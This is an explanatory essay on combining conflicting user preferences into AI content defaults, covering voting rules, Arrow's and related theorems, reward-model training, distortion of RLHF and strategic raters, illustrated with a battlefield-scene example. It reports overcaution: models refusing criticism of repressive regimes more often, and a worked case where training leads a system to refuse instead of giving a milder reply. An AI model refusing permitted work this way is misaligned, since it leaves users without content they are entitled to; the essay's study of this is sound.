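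The Board has also begun to examine chatbots. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it assessed how well language models protect free expression. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026), models refused requests to criticize repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests to criticize more democratic ones. The Board could only recommend changes to the other companies it studied, which included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An expert board also serves a different purpose from a public exercise, since it can overrule a company but its 20 members were not chosen to represent users or the people AI content affects.

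Public bodies can consult people without a company's involvement. In May 2026 California opened an online discussion of AI policy to every resident through its Engaged California programme. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the most popular themes were making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The results will "help guide" policy, so they don't bind the state, and they are too general to settle what a chatbot should write. Opening a consultation to everyone also brings back the problem that volunteers select themselves. The grading system proposed in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) therefore includes whether the public knows that a process exists and is willing and able to take part.

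More ambitious plans remain proposals. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, though it would consider the speed of AI development rather than content policy. AI companies are now asking for more regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and summarises proposals on government testing, audits, disclosure and the release of new models. None of these proposals would give the public a binding vote on what the models refuse to write.

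A company could try a binding vote on a small scale without waiting for a law. For the rule on gore in fiction, it could announce which versions it considers safe enough to adopt, let an outside organisation choose the cases and the sample of participants, and promise to adopt whichever version wins. The company would use its knowledge of hidden risks to exclude versions before the vote, while participants could still challenge its reasons.

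## Can conflicting rankings be combined into one default?

A company that promises to adopt the winner of a vote must also say how it will count the votes. Different methods can produce different winners from the same rankings, even if everyone has a settled opinion and reports it honestly.

Suppose a request for a battlefield scene doesn't say how graphic the scene should be. The system could write it in full, write a toned-down version or refuse, and 100 users rank these three defaults.

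| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Full | Toned-down | Refuse |
| 40 | Toned-down | Refuse | Full |

The company could compare the options two at a time. Full beats toned-down by 60 votes to 40 and beats refusal by the same margin. This makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins all its head-to-head votes.

The company could also use the Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed. Each user gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third:

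- Full: 60 × 2 = 120
- Toned-down: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- Refuse: 40 × 1 = 40

The toned-down reply now wins. But if the company removes refusal as an option, the full reply wins 60 to 40 under either method, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever chooses which replies people rank can therefore decide the policy.

### Is the compromise a fault or a merit?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of rankings with five people and three colours. Three people like blue best, then red, then green. The other two like red best, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6, which the researchers consider counterintuitive because most people like blue best.

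The result is easier to defend for the battlefield scene. A toned-down default gives 40 users their first choice and 60 their second, while a full default gives 60 users their first choice and 40 their last. The 60 users also lose little under the toned-down default if they can ask for more detail.

The Borda count rewards broad acceptability, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a research survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). They also report the classic criticism that bland options can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A company that set every default by Borda count might produce a lot of fiction like the ChatGPT fight scene whose hero always recovered instantly.

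However, the compromise wins under the Borda count only if enough users find it acceptable. The novelist would rather have a refusal than a softened scene. If more than 20 of the 60 users who want the full scene agreed with her, the toned-down version would drop below 120 points and the full scene would win by both methods.

### When every default loses to another

Sometimes no option wins all its head-to-head votes. Suppose that users fall into three equal groups:

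| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Full | Toned-down | Refuse |
| Cautious | Toned-down | Refuse | Full |
| All-or-nothing | Refuse | Full | Toned-down |

All-or-nothing users would rather an AI didn't write about war at all, but if it does, they don't want it to sanitize the subject.

Permissive and all-or-nothing users prefer a full response to a toned-down one. Permissive and cautious users prefer a toned-down response to a refusal. Cautious and all-or-nothing users prefer a refusal to a full response. So whichever default the company adopts, two-thirds of users will prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. The majority's preferences are circular even though each user's ranking is consistent. The Borda count doesn't help, because all three options tie.

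If the company holds a vote between two of the options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. For example, full beats toned-down and then loses to refusal. Staff who know the rankings could get any result they wanted by choosing the order of the votes.

### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could avoid such problems. His theorem applies when a finite group of people rank at least three options, with ties allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), no method of turning their rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

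- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
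- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Head-to-head voting fails the social ordering condition, as the three equal groups show. The Borda count fails independence. Suppose the 40 users who like the toned-down scene best move refusal from second place to last. The full scene now gets 160 points and beats the toned-down scene, which still has 140, even though every user ranks those two scenes in the same order as before.

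A company can satisfy independence and avoid cycles by always following one employee's ranking, but that employee would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. If the company instead always chose the toned-down scene, it would violate weak Pareto whenever everyone preferred something else.

Independence is the most tempting condition to give up. It would prevent staff from changing the winner by adding an option nobody wants, but it also requires the company to ignore useful information. When 40 users rank the full scene below a refusal, their ranking suggests that they object to it quite strongly, and the Borda count takes this into account.

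Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. If a company collects scores instead of rankings and assumes that different people's scores are comparable, his theorem no longer rules out a consistent way to combine them, but the company has to justify that assumption.

Arrow's theorem means that a company that says "users want" a default should also explain how it counted their rankings. The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally bad or that cycles are common.

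### When rankings fit one scale of strictness

Cycles disappear if everyone's ranking is single-peaked, a condition the economist Duncan Black studied. It applies to options that can be arranged along a line, such as refuse, toned-down and full, which run from strictest to most permissive. A person's ranking is single-peaked if they have a favourite point on the line and like options less the further they are from it in either direction.

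Black showed that if an odd number of people all have single-peaked rankings on the same line, head-to-head voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when everyone lines up by their favourite option. With an even number of people, ties can occur.

The rankings in the 60–40 example fit the scale of strictness. If the 100 users line up by their favourite option, from strictest to least strict, the first 40 favour toned-down and the other 60 favour full. The two users in the middle both favour full, so full wins.

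All-or-nothing users don't fit this scale, because they prefer both ends to the middle. Rearranging the options doesn't help, because three options can be placed on a line that fits everyone's ranking only if there is one that nobody ranks last, which can go in the middle. In the cycle, each option is somebody's last choice. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, confirms that no arrangement fits these rankings.

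Questions about content are most likely to fit one scale when the replies differ in only one way, such as how many wounds the scene describes or how much the soldiers swear. They are less likely to fit when the replies also differ in honesty or tone. A refusal leaves out the violence, but it also tells the user that something is missing. Someone who dislikes hidden edits can reasonably rank the toned-down version below both the full scene and a refusal.

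A company can sometimes deal with this by splitting the question, asking separately how graphic the scene should be and whether the system must say when it has left something out. People's rankings on each question are more likely to fit a line, though some people's answer to the first may depend on the answer to the second. Splitting isn't always necessary. Black's condition guarantees no cycle, but a large majority can also prevent one when a few people's rankings don't fit.

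### Why reward models rank replies as the Borda count does

Most training involves no formal vote. Raters choose between pairs of replies, and the company fits a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that such a model ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, which in this setting means each reply's average share of wins against the others. The proof requires several conditions:

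- The company has unlimited comparisons.
- Every pair of replies is equally likely to appear.
- The model can give any reply any score, independently of the others.
- Training includes a small penalty for extreme scores, so that a single best set of scores always exists.

Raters can disagree, but the model is fitted without information about who made each choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that when the scores fit the data as well as possible, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A reply that wins more often on average must therefore have a higher score.

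In the 60–40 example, the best-fitting model, ignoring the small penalty, scores the toned-down scene 0.31 above the full scene and the full scene 1.24 above a refusal. It makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Toned-down or full | 40% | 58% |
| Full or refuse | 60% | 78% |
| Toned-down or refuse | 100% | 82% |

The model's average win rates are right. For example, the toned-down scene's two win rates average 70 per cent in both columns. But the model predicts that most users prefer the toned-down scene to the full one, when 60 per cent actually prefer the full one. A system trained to earn high scores would learn to tone down the scene.

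*Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates how combining conflicting rankings can hurt a minority. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, who are mostly wealthy and would rather read about topics other than Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most students a little but seriously harms those who need the money.

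An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that reward models amount to a voting rule even when their designers don't intend to choose one. Apparently technical choices about the data are therefore important.

One such choice is how often each kind of reply appears. Suppose the company draws pairs at random from a pool with equal numbers of full and toned-down scenes. Toned-down scenes score highest if refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool, and full scenes do if refusals make up less. With one reply of each kind, refusals are a third of the pool, so the toned-down scene scores highest. If the company adds two near-copies of each scene, refusals fall to a seventh of the pool and full scenes score highest.

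Near-copies are common because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a reply less weight when many others are similar to it. The company still has to decide what counts as similar, because two battle scenes may share nearly every word and differ only in whether they show the wounds.

Some developers resolve disagreement before training by replacing the raters' individual answers on each pair with the majority's verdict. The reward model then ranks replies by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. The full reply wins two, the toned-down reply wins one and the refusal wins none, so this step alone would make the full reply the winner.

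### When the model can't give every reply its own score

A real reward model uses the same internal settings to score every reply, so improving one score can make another worse. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a model can, as a result, score one reply below another even when every voter prefers the first. In the 60–40 example, the model could score a refusal above the toned-down scene, even though all 100 users prefer the scene.

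The proposed explanation is that training can separate scores only by a limited total amount, and it separates them more for comparisons that are common or involve very different replies. A comparison on which everyone agrees may therefore have too little influence to determine the order of the replies.

This failure can happen with quite flexible models, including small neural networks. But Hollender and Kraiczy construct special sets of replies to produce it, so their proofs don't show how often it occurs in large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under idealised assumptions, well-balanced comparison data can prevent it for the simplest models.

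More flexible models have a different problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines a cycle of three replies in which each beats the next by two-thirds to one-third, as in the three equal groups. The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, to match a two-thirds majority. The three gaps around the cycle would therefore have to add up to 3 × ln 2, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the reply where it began.

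A crude reward model that can't distinguish a full scene from a toned-down one would not detect this cycle. A better model can distinguish them, but no set of scores can represent the cycle. In tests on three datasets of real preferences, a moderately detailed model often fitted people's choices best. A company therefore can't resolve deep disagreement among its users just by training a more capable reward model.

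### What rankings hide about satisfaction

The 60–40 rankings can't show which default would satisfy people most on average. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and everyone's favourite reply gives them 1 and their least favourite 0. The full scene then has an average satisfaction of 0.6. If the 60 users who prefer it get satisfaction x from the toned-down version, the average for toned-down is:

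average satisfaction = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × x

If x is 0.9, the toned-down version averages 0.94 and is clearly better than the full version. If x is 0.1, the toned-down version averages 0.46 and the full version is better. The two are equal when x is one third. Users would submit the same rankings in all three cases.

Researchers measure what a company can lose from this missing information as distortion:

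distortion = best possible average satisfaction / average satisfaction achieved, in the worst case

A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best result, while one with a distortion of 2 could deliver as little as half the possible average satisfaction.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of RLHF and its alternatives in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably people choose the reply they like more. When β is 5, a person chooses the better reply about 62 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 1.

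This inconsistency helps because it shows how strong people's preferences are. If x is 0.9, the 60 users only slightly prefer the full scene and will often pick the toned-down one. The toned-down version then wins the head-to-head comparison with about 62 per cent of choices. If x is 0.1, the same users nearly always choose the full scene, which wins with about 60 per cent.

Even so, some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and 9 per cent of users get satisfaction 1 from the full scene and 0 from any other reply. The other 91 per cent get 0 from the full scene and 0.04 from any other reply. Every comparison splits about 50–50, because the few users with strong preferences offset the many with weak ones. On average, the full scene gives about two and a half times as much satisfaction as any other reply, but a company using these comparisons to choose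 among many replies could find it only by luck.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

minimum distortion = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 39 per cent of the highest possible average satisfaction. Ordinary results could be much better than this worst case.

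### Does RLHF lose much more than it has to?

If training can change the system without limit, RLHF's distortion when β is large is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. It is at most the square of the minimum. But developers normally keep the trained system close to the model they started with, to stop it from drifting into strange behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that under this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

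Their three-reply example can be adapted to the battlefield. Suppose β is 5 and the comparison data contain about 150 full scenes for every one toned-down scene and one refusal.

| Users | Satisfaction with full | Satisfaction with toned-down | Satisfaction with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Refusals win 3.6 per cent of comparisons against the full scene, and toned-down scenes win 3.2 per cent. Nearly all the data come from these comparisons, so the reward model scores refusals slightly higher than toned-down scenes. Toned-down scenes would win about 71 per cent of direct comparisons with refusals, but the data contain hardly any of those.

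Suppose the company's starting model almost never writes a full scene. Training that keeps the system close to this model can't make full scenes common, which leaves toning down or refusing. Refusing scores higher, so the system learns to refuse. Average satisfaction is 0.03, when it could have been 0.19.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this kind of failure comes from the data rather than from RLHF itself. In the example, full scenes dominate the comparisons but are almost absent from the starting model's output. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. Under representative conditions, this version's distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B measures the largest mismatch between the replies in the comparison data and those the starting model writes. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion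 is within a constant factor of the minimum.

The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, put no limit on the scores, and leave open what happens when the data match the starting model. Oko and colleagues limit the scores and ask how the loss depends on the mismatch. They describe the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

A company can therefore reduce the risk by asking raters to compare replies from the model it is about to train. Meta's characters team did something similar by sampling new conversations for each generation of its model. Reusing the PRISM ratings of other models' replies could create a much larger mismatch.

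Both analyses assume that people choose inconsistently only because they are nearly indifferent. The student who kept contradicting himself about two bets was inconsistent for a different reason, so neither guarantee covers people like him. Low distortion also means only that average satisfaction is high, so a default can have low distortion even if 40 per cent of users rank it last.

### Alternatives to a single score

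Several proposed methods keep more information about disagreement. The table compares their results with those of the methods already described.

| Method | 60–40 example | Three equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head votes | Full | No winner |
| Borda count or standard reward model | Toned-down | Three-way tie |
| Reward model trained on majority verdicts | Full | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | Full every time | Each reply a third of the time |
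| Distribution of scores | Toned-down if the company avoids divisive replies | No clear winner |
| Guarantees for each group | Full for the 60, toned-down for the 40 | Each group's first choice |

The last row assumes that the system can tell which group a user belongs to.

A maximal lottery assigns each reply a probability, p, so that no other reply would beat the lottery on average. For every reply z:

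sum over replies y of p(y) × (share who prefer y to z − share who prefer z to y) ≥ 0

The lottery always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it always selects the full scene in the 60–40 example. In the cycle, it selects each reply with a probability of one third.

If the groups differ in size, the lottery's probabilities are unequal. Suppose permissive users are 40 per cent of the population, cautious users 35 per cent and all-or-nothing users 25 per cent. The lottery would select the full scene 50 per cent of the time, a refusal 30 per cent and the toned-down scene 20 per cent. The toned-down scene would narrowly win a Borda count of the same rankings, despite being the lottery's least likely result.

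Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). They train a system to write replies that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival system, without giving each reply a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the minimum distortion even when the comparison data don't match the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also favour NLHF because maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choices.

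Random defaults are a poor fit for content policy, however. Users already complain when a system blocks one picture and allows a similar one, and a lottery would treat even identical requests differently. It also wouldn't work as a limit, because users could keep trying. If each attempt had a one-third chance of producing a full scene, a user who made the same request five times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one. Randomness suits harmless variation better, such as whether a story opens with the weather or the soldiers.

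*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. Zhang and colleagues used similar models to detect disagreement. In the 60–40 example, the full scene would get a wide range of scores because people either love it or hate it, and the toned-down scene would get a narrower one. A company could then choose the toned-down scene to avoid a divisive reply, or have the system ask the user what they want.

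The researchers tested this on a mixture of ratings for helpfulness and ratings for avoiding harm. The range of scores showed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising replies with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer replies that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's restrictions. But a wide range can also come from inconsistent choices, and avoiding every divisive reply would bring back the problem of blandness.

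### Protecting people who lose the vote

The methods that aim for the highest average can leave some users with their last choice. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, instead look for changes that improve the results for every user. If the battlefield default is a refusal, switching to toned-down meets this standard because all 100 users prefer it. Switching to full doesn't, because 40 users would be worse off. But if the default is already full, no change is better for everyone, so the company would have to keep it. The standard therefore protects users who benefit from the existing default, even when that default is bad.

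Companies that want to balance average satisfaction against fairness need to know how strongly people feel. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude that a single system for users with different tastes should aim for the highest average satisfaction, but that this requires extra information about the raters. Halpern and colleagues give an example of why the average may not be enough. One reply gives every user a satisfaction of 2, while another gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first reply and 3 for the second, so a company that compared replies by multiplying would choose the first.

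One comparison per person can't reveal how strongly people feel, but under some assumptions two per person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that adding response times to anonymous choices makes it possible to recover the population's average preference, assuming people decide faster when they feel more strongly. A slow answer about a battle scene, though, may only mean that the rater was reading carefully.

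A company can also give different groups different replies instead of looking for one default that suits everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method for doing this with information the system has about its users, such as their settings or custom instructions. The method needs only one comparison per person and can handle people who belong to several groups. With enough data, it gives every group the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, the group gets close to the best possible result.

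Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used separate ratings to measure satisfaction. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. This means that the best single coffee for that group would have been, on average, 8 per cent better than what its members got with the method, and 28 per cent better than what they got with NLHF.

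In the 60–40 example, this method could give all 100 users their first choice. But the company has to choose the groups in advance, and they need to predict what people want. Knowing that a user writes fiction might help a lot, while knowing their age band might not help at all. Small groups also need more data, so novelists could wait a long time for a reliable result. If the system's information about its users doesn't help predict their taste in battle scenes, the method can't guarantee a better result than a single default.

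## What goes wrong when people vote on rules or misreport what they want?

A company can give different groups different defaults, but a written rule applies to everyone. The rule usually sets conditions and a result that follows from them. People may accept every condition and still reject the result. They may also vote tactically once they know how the company will count their votes.

### Majorities that contradict one another

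Suppose a rule lets the system produce violent text only if (a) the purpose is legitimate and (b) the text doesn't target a real person. A novelist asks for a scene in which a hated general, who closely resembles a living politician, dies slowly. Voters disagree about whether political revenge is a legitimate purpose, and about whether a character with an invented name counts as a real person.

| Voters | Legitimate purpose? | No real target? | Produce the scene? |
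|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgments are inconsistent even though each voter's own judgments are consistent. Two-thirds of voters think the scene meets condition (a), two-thirds think it meets condition (b), and two-thirds want the system to refuse it.

Majority votes on a rule's conditions can contradict the majority's view of the outcome, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract existed and most may find that the defendant broke it, although only one judge in three considers the defendant liable. With more conditions, a majority can accept each condition even though every voter rejects the outcome. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three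 employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each supports the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the purchase. A content rule with three conditions could likewise require a system to write something that no voter thinks it should write.

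Replacing majority voting with some other method doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that when a group must judge two separate claims and also whether both are true, no method can meet all of these conditions, given here as List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, restates them:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
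- **Anonymity:** all voters count equally, so if two people swapped answers the result would stay the same.
- **Systematicity:** the method decides every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question.
- **Collective rationality:** the group answers every question, and its answers never contradict one another.

The result resembles Arrow's theorem but concerns yes-or-no judgements on connected questions. A company that wants a workable rule has to give up one of the conditions.

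| Condition given up | What the company could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Hold discussions and hope that views converge | The contradiction remains if they don't |
| Anonymity | Let its staff settle contradictions | Voters don't decide the hardest cases |
| Systematicity | Hold votes on the conditions and derive the result | The system may write what most voters oppose |
| Collective rationality | Require a very large majority for every answer | Some questions get no answer |

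The majority needed for consistency grows with the number of questions. If people vote on k connected questions, more than (k − 1)/k of them must support an answer before the group adopts it. The novelist's case has three questions, so each answer needs support from more than two-thirds of voters. Each majority in that case is exactly two-thirds, so the group would decide nothing. A rule with five conditions has six questions, including the result, so each answer needs more than five-sixths. Polis users also vote on statements one at a time, so principles that are each popular can still conflict when a model must apply them together.

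### Should people vote on the conditions or the outcome?

The system writes the scene if the company asks people only about the conditions, but refuses if it asks only about the outcome. Votes on conditions have an advantage because they give the company reasons it can apply to the next request. A vote on the outcome settles one case, but the company can't tell from it whether people objected to the purpose or the target.

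Voting on each condition separately can also be more accurate than voting on the outcome. Suppose the scene meets both conditions, and each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of judging each condition correctly. The majority will be right about both conditions roughly 96 per cent of the time. But only about 36 per cent of individual voters will accept both, so a vote on the outcome will almost always give the wrong answer.

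Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, show that voting on conditions is always better than voting on the outcome for reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, voting on the outcome is sometimes more reliable. Both findings assume that the question has a true answer, which is reasonable when the question is whether the general is a disguised politician, but less so when it is whether political revenge is a legitimate purpose.

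Dietrich and List (2007) explain in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* that voting on conditions gives people a motive to lie. Suppose each of the three groups has 100 voters. Those who accept the purpose but object to the target want a refusal, yet their honest votes help condition (a) pass with 200 votes. If 51 of them vote against (a), it gets only 149 votes and fails, so the system refuses the scene. If the vote were on the outcome alone, they could vote honestly for a refusal.

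People who care about the company's reasons have no motive to lie in this way. But Dietrich and List show that if everyone cares only about the outcome, the two methods produce the same outcome once people vote strategically. A company should therefore be cautious about votes on conditions when campaigners already know which result they want. It could ask each person about both the conditions and the outcome. That wouldn't remove the contradiction, but staff would see it before they wrote the rule.

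### Sen's paradox and other people's reading

People also vote on what others may read. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting such preferences can conflict with personal freedom. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
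| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude finds the book obscene but would rather read it than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

Sen applied two principles. People should decide matters that concern only their own reading, and if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Together they produce a cycle:

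1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake. Prude decides, so nobody reading it is better.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so Lewd reading it is better.
3. Both people prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it is better.

Prude reading the book is therefore better than Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Whichever outcome society picks, another is better according to one of the principles. Sen proved that no method can work for every set of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, and also let at least two people each control at least one such choice.

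A company faces the same conflict if it promises both to let adults decide how graphic their own fiction is and to adopt any change that all its users prefer. The two promises can become incompatible when users care about what is in one another's fiction. For example, in a survey about what AI should be able to create, someone who would never request a battle scene can vote to stop the novelist from getting one.

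One reply is to discount people's preferences about other people's private choices. Lewd would then read the book and Prude wouldn't. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the company would be overriding a unanimous preference. Defenders can answer that this agreement deserves little weight because it depends on Prude's wish to control Lewd and Lewd's wish to annoy Prude. Sen came to favour limiting the unanimity principle based on why people hold their preferences.

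The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested instead that people could waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd left it alone, and both would be happier. Sen objected that checking whether they kept the bargain would itself intrude on their private lives. Such a bargain is even less realistic among millions of users who have never met.

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, rejected the idea that society should rank these outcomes at all. He saw rights as limits on what society may decide. People first make the choices that are theirs to make, and society then chooses among the options that remain. For a chatbot company, this would mean not putting private requests to a vote, even if everyone would sometimes have preferred a different result.

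Discounting and Nozick's approach both depend on a workable definition of "private". A woman who objects to sexual deepfakes of herself has a preference about what other people generate, but the deepfakes use her likeness. A company that ignored every preference about other people's requests would ignore hers, so companies should ask people why they object. "I don't want anyone reading this" is a reason to discount an objection, while "this shows me" or "this would help someone hurt me" is a reason to investigate it.

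### No voting method always rewards honesty

A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this is very hard to achieve. According to their theorem, as Dietrich and List state it, a dictatorship is the only strategyproof method that meets three conditions:

- It accepts every possible set of rankings.
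- At least three options can win.
- It always produces a definite winner.

With only two options, an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof. The theorem means that under any method meeting its conditions, other than a dictatorship, somebody could gain by lying in at least some situations. It doesn't mean that lying always helps or that people will know when it does.

Users can change the result of a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the 60–40 example, the toned-down battle scene beat the full one by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 users who want the full scene falsely rank a refusal above the toned-down scene, the toned-down scene drops to 119 points and the full scene wins. The company can't tell from the rankings which users are lying, because the novelist really does prefer a refusal to a toned-down scene.

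Standard reward models rank replies much as the Borda count does, so An and Du warn that raters who understand the method can have a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, a rater who wants full scenes could pick refusals over toned-down scenes to lower the ranking of the toned-down ones.

### Exaggerating on a 0–100 scale

Cheating is even simpler when people give scores. Suppose five people each choose how graphic battle scenes should be by default, from 0 to 100, and the company takes the average. The novelist's ideal is 60, and the others honestly answer 30, 40, 50 and 70.

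| Novelist's answer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 58 | 50 |
| 0 | 38 | 40 |

The novelist answers 100, which moves the average from 50 to 58, close to what she wants. In general, changing one answer by d points moves the average of n answers by d/n. If the person who wants 40 retaliates by answering 0, the average returns to 50, and the company has the same policy as before but two false answers.

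The median, the middle answer, removes this incentive. It depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it, so the novelist can't raise it by moving from 60 to 100. She can move it only by answering below 50, which takes it further from her ideal. This result assumes single-peaked preferences, so it doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers methods that must also work for people who prefer both extremes to the middle.

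However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 people want a level of 40 and 49 want 100, the median is 40, even if the 49 care much more. The median also limits the effect of exaggerated answers, but not of extra voters. If two of the novelist's friends join the original five voters and both answer 100, the median rises to 60.

### Strategic raters in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies raters who know that their choices will influence the final system. In a battlefield version of one of its examples, one rater cares only about vividness, the other cares only about restraint, and the system picks the reply with the highest total satisfaction.

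| | Balanced reply | Vivid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Restraint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total satisfaction if both raters are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the vividness fan pretends to dislike restraint | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the system gives the balanced reply, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. But the rater who prefers vividness can make choices that suggest a dislike of restraint. The system then gives the vivid reply, which is worth 0.75 to that rater and nothing to the other.

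In the worst case, a single rater can make the outcome almost worthless to the group by faking a strong opinion on a quality nobody cares about. For example, if only one reply mentions horses, a rater who wants that reply for another reason can pretend to love horses.

Making honesty the best strategy can also lower raters' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver no more than 1/k of the best possible total, or 1 per cent with 100 raters. For example, a method that always obeys one rater is strategyproof, but it will choose that rater's favourite reply even when the other 99 get nothing from it. The same rater's second choice might have been nearly as good for that rater and ideal for everybody else.

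The researchers avoid this worst case by adding an assumption and accepting that raters will have a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The added assumption is that the system can adjust each quality independently, for example by making a scene more graphic without making it less honest.

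The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Collecting that many would be hard in a public exercise like OpenAI's, where each participant reviewed at most 20 requests.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler strategyproof method, the random dictatorship. For each request, the system draws a rater at random and does what that person would choose. Raters can't improve their chance of being drawn by lying, and they get a worse result if they lie and are drawn. Instead of running an actual lottery, developers can train one model whose varied replies have the same or nearly the same average effect.

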